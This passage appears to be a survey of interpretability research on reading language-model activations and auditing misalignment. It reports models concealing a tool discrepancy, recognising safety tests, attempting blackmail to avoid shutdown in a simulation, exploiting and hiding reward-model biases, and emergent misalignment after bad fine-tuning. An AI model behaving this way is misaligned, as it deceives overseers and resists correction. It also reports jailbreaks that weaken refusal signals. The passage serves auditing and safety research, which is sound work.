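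Zhao and colleagues used steering to test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects. They added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although either direction could make a model refuse harmless instructions when the question wasn't added. The researchers conclude that steering along the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm.

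That conclusion depends on what "No" means. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as refusing to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by making refusal words more likely. If so, it would make "No" more likely whatever the model judged, and the experiment couldn't detect a change in its judgement. Asking whether the prompt is harmless would help, because "No" would then mean that it is harmful. The result for the harmfulness direction doesn't have this problem, because that direction produced "Certainly", the opposite of a refusal word.

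The two concepts are also more separate in some layers of a model than in others. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal were closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late layers. Each concept may also need more than one direction. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied between kinds of risk, while the refusal direction was more consistent.

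The comparison between base and instruct models is clearer for harm than for partisanship. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that harmfulness was already decodable in base models, and that instruct models responded to it with stronger and more selective refusal signals. Models thus seem to acquire much of their information about harm in pre-training and a response to it in post-training.

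A model can give a harmful answer even when its internal state indicates that the prompt is harmful. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe detected harmful intent with an AUROC of 0.946, but 62 of 200 harmful prompts still got a harmful answer despite an internal score on the dangerous side. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. Their detector, which used the harmfulness signal, caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks in a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

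A model can have a clear signal for harmful requests that has little to do with its representation of care or fairness, and how much the two overlap depends on the model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured the fraction of the harm direction that lies in the space spanned by the directions for the concepts in Moral Foundations Theory. The fraction was 0.18 in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS and 0.46 in OLMo-3, compared with about 0.04 by chance. In GPT-OSS, the harm direction also had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the refusal direction.

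## Describing activations in words

Probes are little help when a model behaves strangely and nobody knows which concept to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and nobody would have thought to train a probe for "this user is really a Russian speaker". Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts, but someone still has to work out what each feature means. Several groups have therefore developed methods that describe the contents of an activation directly in words. These descriptions are easy to read, but it is hard to tell whether they are true.

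### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of language models to translate activations into English and back (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One model, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Both start as copies of the model under study.

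If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of $\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2}{E\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar h$ and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.7.

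The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser can't, because its output is sampled text, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text, then penalised it for moving too far from that style. Training on the summaries gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For the summaries, the researchers prompted Opus 4.5 to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point in the text, so the verbaliser first learned from Opus 4.5's guesses about another model.

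### Testing the explanations

On five tests with known answers, explanations became more informative during training, though some of the gains were small. On a classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers point out that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five. The tests therefore show that the explanations improved, but not that they reveal anything hidden.

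The explanations also contain many false claims about the text, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training. For instance, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

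The researchers edited the explanations to test whether they describe something that affects the output. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the end of this line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the results. About half the time, the next line then ended in "mouse" or "house". But the edited text contained "mouse", so the steering may only have made that word more likely.

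A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave one even though the user asked for an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered along the difference, which produced more odd numbers than steering along a random direction. They see this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that the steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may just respond as it would to a different prompt. The result shows that the internal state influences the choice of number, but that state could represent the instructions rather than a belief. The setup is also fragile, since the original behaviour didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

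### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the explanations to investigate the unexpected Russian reply. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and even before the user mentioned vodka. In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the explanations kept mentioning the language that the model would switch to and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples. The explanations only had to suggest a hypothesis that the researchers could check, so not every sentence in them had to be true.

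In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

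The audit also looked for unspoken beliefs about being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a safety test, the result is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The researchers took explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if a grader found a reference to testing in any of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, and the full paper give these rates:

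| Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Safety test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal coding sessions | 4% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

The model never voiced suspicion in the test of destructive actions. The rate was above 5% for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion.

A low rate could come from grader error alone, because a grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts. Rates of 16% and 26% are harder to explain that way. The rate also changed as expected. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away, and more realistic prompts did not raise it in any of 11 evaluations.

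Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way. The grader's examples support this objection. It counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness, although a model could recognise the style of a science benchmark without suspecting a test. Other explanations are closer to suspicion, such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which came from a simulation in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In that simulation, the model openly voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the method flagged, so the method can also miss awareness.

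### A model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test with a known answer on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training documents described 52 invented biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model had encoded the fact that its habits exploited these biases.

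Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time with other tools. When the agents could search just the first-stage training documents, they often found the answer almost immediately, and the explanations didn't help. The choice of layer also mattered, because explanations from a later layer didn't mention reward models.

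The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the invented biases. When it explained an activation from a chocolate recipe as an instance of "known reward model biases", some of that explanation may have come from its own memory rather than the activation. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to uncover the objective, but it matters for attribution, because the explanation is supposed to show what was active while the model wrote the recipe.

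### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, another Anthropic study introduced the lens that Shone and Dunlap later used to interpret neurons. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to know which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. An older method, the logit lens, treats a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the most likely tokens. It works poorly in early layers, where the model represents information differently. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this with a matrix for each layer:

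$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the last layer at the same token or a later one, $t'$. $J_\ell$ is the average of this derivative over tokens and 1,000 texts, so that it reflects what the model is generally disposed to output rather than what it does in one context. $W_U$ is the model's matrix for turning a final activation into a score for each token. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens.

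When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranked highly in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activation's component along the "spider" direction with an equal one along "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the swap did not work merely because the "ant" direction already contained some "6".

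Gurnee and colleagues also derived concept directions without the lens and split each one into two parts, a combination of a few lens directions and the remainder. They then swapped concepts using only one part at a time.

| Task | Lens part's share of variance | Success with lens part | Success with remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming something the model was told to think of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
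| Answering two-step questions | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

The first task counted as a success if the new item was among the five most likely words, and the second if the new answer was the most likely one. When the researchers stopped the remainder from re-creating the concept along lens directions in later layers, its success rate fell to 0% on the first task and 6% on the second.

Some of this advantage follows from how the lens works, because it selects directions for their average effect on the output. More surprisingly, some outputs don't depend on these directions at all. After a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens in each case, so a concept can be visible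 there but used only for some tasks.

### What the lens misses

A model can also use information that does not appear in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens until the researchers asked how long a line was. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised form of misbehaviour could be missing from the lens in the same way.

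The basic lens can only show concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) builds a direction from the text of a longer phrase and compares it with the activation, but this requires a list of candidate phrases. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate. If "loyalty" and "harm" both appear, the model may represent loyalty as excusing the harm or as not excusing it.

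The terms "workspace" and "access" suggest that a concept is already present and a gate lets it in. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tested this idea, mainly on Qwen3.6-27B. The model read a passage in one of several languages and a table that paired languages with symbols. In one version of the task, it had to give the symbol for the passage's language. In another, it answered a question for which the language didn't matter. The language ranked higher in the lens when the model needed it, although task accuracy was 94% in both versions. A single linear probe could decode the language in every version, with 58% accuracy when the language didn't matter and 81% when the model had to name it (chance was about 9%).

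Mazaheri then replaced activations at the final token with activations from a passage in another language, one layer at a time. Replacing them at layer 39 of 64 moved the new language up the lens ranking a few layers later by at least 17 times as much as replacing them at any layer below the middle ones. Replacing only the attention output at layer 39 had 85% of this effect, and none of the MLP outputs tested in the middle layers contributed. Attention therefore seems to gather the information at the point where the task needs it, though the experiment didn't trace that information back to the passage. Mazaheri also found three components that changed the lens ranking by nearly the same amount but differed by a factor of 7.4 in their effect on the answer, so a concept's rank is a poor measure of how much the model uses it.

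### Readings of moral and factual content

An experiment on honesty provides the best evidence that the lens can find moral concepts a model uses. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained it to reply with reflections based on Anthropic's constitution. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise work that presented a fabricated software bug as real. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more common in the lens.

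The intervention is more informative than the lens readings, because training a model to write such words could easily make them appear in the lens. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score back to 0.22 and left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second test, whose system prompt contained a deceptive instruction, removing the directions for 63 such words raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48. The untrained model may therefore use these concepts too, but only in some situations.

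Concepts about the situation can also affect moral behaviour. In the blackmail simulation, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal", along with "fake" and "fictional", as Sonnet 4.5 read about an affair. Removing a set of directions for words like "fake" and "test" reduced the share of responses that openly called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the removal and in 13 after it. It still refused in most runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising the test. Removing the same number of unrelated directions would be a useful control.

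For factual content, the lens showed "fake" and "false" when Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, although the model's answer didn't mention them. In another example, a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and feeling no pain. Before the user asked anything, the instruct model's lens showed "dangerous", while for a dose of 1,000 mg it showed "safe". Neither word appeared in the base model's lens. The base model may still have detected the danger, since probes can decode harmfulness from base models and the lens shows only what a model is disposed to say.

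The closest the lens comes to reading policy positions is in tests where Sonnet 4.5 chose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. The researchers first found which option the model preferred, then made its answer begin with the other. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, much more than in the base model or when the answer began with the preferred option. The model still argued for the option it had been given in 88% of cases, so an objection seems to have been active without affecting the answer. The lens detects a conflict in these cases, but it doesn't show which values are behind it.

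### Activation oracles

A researcher who wants to know about fairness could read hundreds of explanations that never mention it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations, so a researcher can ask about fairness directly. In their example, a model plays Taboo and gives clues to the word "tree" without saying it. The trained model, called an oracle, receives the first model's activations, and its answers identify the first model's goal and the word.

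As Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes it, an oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder token, whose activation $r$ in an early layer becomes

$$r' = r + \lVert r \rVert\, \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $h$ is the activation in question. The addition therefore always has the same length as $r$. The training questions have known answers, for example about a system prompt that the oracle can't see or the tokens next to the activation. Karvonen and colleagues found that a greater variety of training tasks consistently improved the results.

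In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) unexpectedly found that training an oracle on a particular model's activations made it worse at reading that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. The results below are for the models that gave hints about their word.

| Oracle trained on | Gave the word | Gave the word or a close associate |
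|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Probes could still decode the word inside the oracles that failed to give it, so these oracles had the information but failed to turn it into an answer. An oracle may learn to ignore a concept that is present in every training activation, because that concept never helps it choose between answers. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the word. An auditor who trains an oracle on a suspect model could still end up with one that misses the concept they are looking for.

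A question can also lead an oracle to guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes in wording changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An autoencoder's explanations can also be false, but it produces them without a question that could suggest an answer.

### Invented explanations

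The content of a fluent description of an activation can come from the describer instead of the target model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions often reflected the describer's knowledge of the world more than the target's. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) discusses a related problem, text inversion, in which the describer reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and bases its answer on that text. If it recovers "She kicked the dog", it can write that the target is considering cruelty, whether or not the target represents cruelty.

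Researchers can check for text inversion using models trained to hide a word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same text to models trained to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations stated the hidden word at 14 to 27% of positions and differed between the models, which they couldn't have done if they relied on the text alone. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, had a verbaliser describe the difference, and recovered the hidden word for most of their models. But training a model to hide one word probably leaves an unusually strong trace, so these results may not carry over to subtler concepts.

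Explanations can mislead readers and still get a high reconstruction score. If a verbaliser always wrote "care" for betrayal and "betrayal" for care, and its reconstructor swapped them back, the explanations would mislead every reader without changing the score. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn from an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against a private code in the wording but doesn't show that the statements are true. Denamganaï cites an autoencoder that started from implausible claims and reached nearly the same reconstruction score as the standard one, although judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

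Denamganaï therefore tested whether explanations help a reader to tell true accounts from false ones. Each true account of a conversation appeared alongside rivals with one or two altered claims. A language model ranked them using different kinds of evidence. Its score was

$$\text{gain} = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

where $s$ is its ranking score, 1 is a perfect score and $s_0$ is the score it gets with evidence from the wrong conversation. If $s_0$ is 0.40, for example, a score of 0.47 is a gain of 12%.

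| Evidence | Gain |
|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 92–100% |
| Explanation from an autoencoder | 12% (Qwen2.5-7B), about 25% (Gemma-3-12B) |
| Answer from an activation oracle | 19% |
| Words from the logit lens | at most 7% |

For Qwen, gains were 58 to 74% when the task was only to pick the right conversation. The explanations were thus much better for identifying the topic than for telling true details from false ones, which fits Anthropic's advice to read them for themes. These models are much smaller than Opus 4.6, whose explanations may be more accurate.

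An auditor who has the conversation doesn't need its contents explained, so explanations would be more valuable for facts about the model's own processing, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused its answer. Denamganaï determined whether a hint had this effect by running the models again without it. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the autoencoders' explanations never mentioned the hint.

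Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, and none of their improvements to the method raised the score. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe counts against this explanation, at least for the two models it was tested on.

Bazzani and Mossing did find information that a model fails to report when asked. Qwen3-8B judged an author's native language and age group, and a book's historical period, more accurately from explanations of its activations than from the text, for nearly every wording of the question. The verbaliser might have inferred some of this itself, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

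They also rewarded the verbaliser for true claims and penalised false ones, which made its checkable claims much more accurate. Applying this reward throughout training made the explanations vague. The reward covers only claims about the text, so claims about the model's reasoning may not have improved. Without the reward, longer training made explanations worse at revealing a book's historical period and the methods behind answers to maths problems, even as reconstruction kept improving.

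## Auditing and changing models through their features

An auditor who finds a harmful answer wants to know which internal concept caused it and whether changing that concept would fix the model. Written explanations of activations, like those that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced for Claude Opus 4.6, can suggest candidate concepts, but someone still has to test them. Much of the evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, because the researchers then know which training caused the misbehavior.

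### Persona features

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, with about 6,000 questions per subject. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), includes an example from a model trained on bad car advice. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, the model's first three were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money, while the original GPT-4o began with freelance work.

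Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the model's features before and after fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They measured each feature's average strength on 44 test prompts and kept the 1,000 that had grown most. Finally, they steered the original model along each feature, and the misaligned models in the opposite direction, to find the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly.

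The most powerful of the ten, which they call the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In one example, German airmen in the Second World War joke about firing on a crowd. In chats, the feature responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Many of the other nine relate to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned a range of characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the kind of character who would give it, who might also give other harmful advice, such as to rob a bank.

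Moral and factual faults partly depended on different features. Steering along the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, while steering along a feature for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors.

The growth of the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This was partly inevitable, because the researchers had ranked the features by how much they grew in nine of those misaligned models. The experiments with diluted data are more convincing. When only 5% of the training answers were bad, the feature was already noticeably stronger, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Visible misalignment required 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code. The feature can therefore reveal bad training data that an ordinary test misses. But its growth at 5% doesn't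 show whether a model will ever misbehave, and the models trained on 5% bad data did not misbehave on these tests.

Reversing the misalignment took at most a few hundred good examples. After retraining on about 120 examples of secure code, the model that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. Retraining it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so some of the original tendency seems to have remained after the misaligned answers had mostly stopped.

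Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy audit, since they already knew what the misbehaviour was and a grading model could detect it. The fine-tuning was also brief, which made its effects easy to isolate. In another test, they left out the 44 prompts and compared features only on the fine-tuning data, as an auditor who didn't know what to look for might. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the 100 that grew most. It isn't clear that an auditor would have recognised their importance without the known misbehaviour to test them on.

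### Features that can cause it, and features that did

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Bad fine-tuning again strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation. In Gemma 3 27B, steering along a single jailbreak feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

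The researchers had chosen 126 features across the four models, mostly by reading their labels, and only 25 could induce misalignment, though that is still far better than chance. In three of the models, they also steered along random features that fine-tuning had strengthened. Each feature's highest misalignment rate averaged 0.2% or less for these random features, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen ones.

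Adding features to a healthy model shows which ones can cause misalignment, but it may not identify the one responsible in a fine-tuned model. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the feature that induced the most misalignment was of little use for repairing the fine-tuned models, because suppressing it did not work across subjects. In Gemma 2, suppressing a different feature, which made the model say that the whole world should worship it, reduced misalignment to about 1%.

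A model can also become misaligned because some of its features have weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, covers the 1,000 features whose strength fell most after bad fine-tuning. Restoring the one that fell most was also the most effective at reducing misalignment, and it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. OpenAI calls this the assistant persona feature. It is most active in practical explanations on web pages and, in chats, at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Several of the other features that helped are active when a text answers a question or gives advice.

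Suppressing these features in the original model did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective and the toxic persona features as the active cause. This explanation fits the results, but a successful repair is poor evidence of what went wrong. The repairs added, at every token, a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation, which may be enough to make almost any model act helpful. In Gemma 2, for example, Vetter and colleagues cut misalignment after bad medical training from 27.5% to 1.25% by strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty, but a lack of politeness is unlikely to have caused the misalignment.

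### Latent attribution

All these studies began with the features whose strength had changed most. But fine-tuning on medical advice presumably also changes features for medical vocabulary, which may not affect whether the advice is harmful. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature had changed and how well it could steer a model towards misalignment. Measuring these changes also requires a well-behaved version of the same model, which an auditor may not have.

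Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimate how much each feature contributed to a bad answer. The method needs only one model, provided that it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly:

1. Sample answers to one prompt until there is a bad one and a good one.
2. Run the model on the prompt followed by the bad answer. For each token of the prompt, record the activation $a$ at a middle layer and the gradient $g$ of the loss $L$, which is minus the log-probability of the answer.
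3. For each feature, estimate how much the loss would rise if the feature's strength returned to its average level.
4. Do the same for the good answer and subtract the result, then average over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of answers.
5. Steer the model along the highest-scoring features and have a language model grade the new answers.

The estimate in step 3 is a first-order Taylor expansion. A small change $\Delta$ in the activation changes the loss by about $g \cdot \Delta$. If $d$ is the feature's direction, with length 1, and $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, then returning the feature to its average level means subtracting $\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d\big)\,d$. The loss therefore changes by

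$$\Delta L \approx -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d\big)$$

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for all two million features, whereas removing each feature separately would take two million runs.

Suppose a feature for villains has a strength of 3, its average is zero, and each unit adds 0.2 to the log-probability of the bad answer. The feature's score for that answer is then about $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Without the feature, the bad answer would be about $e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$ times as likely. If each unit also subtracts 0.1 from the log-probability of the good answer, the feature's score for the good answer is −0.3, and the difference between the two scores is 0.9. Removing the feature would divide the odds of the bad answer against the good one by about $e^{0.9} \approx 2.5$.

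| Invented feature | Strength above average | Effect per unit on bad answer | Effect per unit on good answer | Difference in attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villains | 3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Medical terms | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Insults | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |

Someone who looked only at strength would pick the medical terms, which make both answers slightly more likely. Looking only at gradients would lead them to pick the insults, which could push the model towards the bad answer but had no effect here because they were not active on this prompt.

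Dupre la Tour and Mossing first applied the method to 35 pairs of answers from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. The words closest to the high-scoring features included "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "immoral". They also applied it to 148 pairs from a model that was sometimes too ready to validate a user's beliefs. In both cases, the method's top 100 features included more that could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour than the top 100 chosen by change in strength, and their average effect was larger.

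Of the features the researchers tested, the same one had the largest effect on both misalignment and undesirable validation. They call it "provocative" because it is most active in heated political argument and steering along it makes a model's writing inflammatory. It is not a feature for harm or dishonesty, and an auditor using a set of probes for the moral foundations would probably have missed it.

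### Where the estimate fails

The first-order estimate assumes that every unit of a feature's strength matters equally. Suppose the model is choosing between two words, and the villain feature, at strength 3, adds 2 per unit to the logit of the bad word. With the feature, the bad word's logit is 4.6 higher than the other word's, which gives it a probability of 99%. Strengthening the feature slightly would barely raise that probability, so the gradient is tiny and the estimated effect on the bad word's log-probability is only 0.06 nats. But without the feature, the bad word's logit would be 1.4 lower than the other word's, and its probability would be 20%. The true effect is 1.6 nats, about 27 times the estimate.

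Comparing the two words solves the problem in this case. The estimate for the good word is −5.94, so the two estimates differ by 6.0, which is exactly how much the log-odds change when the feature is removed. This works because log-odds are a linear function of the logits, whatever the probabilities are.

The comparison doesn't help if the effect levels off earlier in the network. If a later neuron responds fully once the villain feature reaches a strength of 1, small changes to the feature when its strength is near 3 make no difference. The feature then scores zero for both answers, even though removing it would switch the neuron off. Two features that can each activate the neuron on their own may both score zero for the same reason. Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest refining the estimate in such cases with integrated gradients, which would include the part of the path where the neuron responds.

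The method also covers only the prompt tokens. The model's activations there can't depend on an answer it hasn't written yet, so they are the same for the good and bad answers, and only the gradients differ. The scores can therefore identify a concept that was active as the model read the question and that favoured the bad answer, but not one that became active only after the model started to write.

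### From features to training data

Steering can suppress an unwanted behavior while the model runs, but a developer who wants to prevent the behavior needs to know which training examples produced it. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated 23 misalignment features. They found stories about villains, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. They then fine-tuned models on documents retrieved for three of the features, after adding matching prompts and cleaning up the text. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

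Questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents had a larger effect, raising misalignment in Gemma 3 to 10.4%, with under 10% of the answers incoherent. Pairs based on random documents raised it to 4.0%, so the content of the documents mattered. But a document can strongly activate a feature without teaching a model to behave that way. The experiment also can't show that such documents originally gave the models these features, because the models' pre-training data are not public.

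Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) provides stronger evidence about cause, because Goodfire retrained the model without the suspected examples. The study examined a fault that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the accepted answer in each pair. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request, but complied 95% of the time if the user added "no more than 50 words".

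The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the two versions of the model differed in this way. They fed both versions' answers to the earlier model and averaged its activations over each answer. The average difference between the activations for the later model's answers and those for the earlier model's gave a direction, $v$, for the change in behaviour. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one to get $u_i$, and ranked the pairs by

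$$\cos(u_i, v) = \frac{u_i \cdot v}{\lVert u_i \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer typically complied with a harmful or explicit request, and the rejected answer refused it. GPT-4o had chosen the accepted answers by scoring several models' replies, so it apparently scored some harmful replies above refusals. Retraining on edited data reduced harmful answers by the following amounts.

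| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove pairs with answers from four of the 20 models that wrote them | 84% |

The probe did better than both a language-model judge and a gradient-based method when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but worse than both when they removed the fewest. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

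These results show that the training pairs contributed to the fault. They don't show that a specific concept in the model caused it, since $v$ could combine several differences between complying and refusing. A probe can find the examples that taught a model to comply, but a person has to decide which of them reflect a bad policy. One of the five top-ranked pairs rewards a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. A pair near the bottom rewards a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's programme, which few people would consider harmful. According to the appendix, removing or swapping the top pairs made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, and swapping also slightly lowered its maths scores.

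### Models built from named concepts

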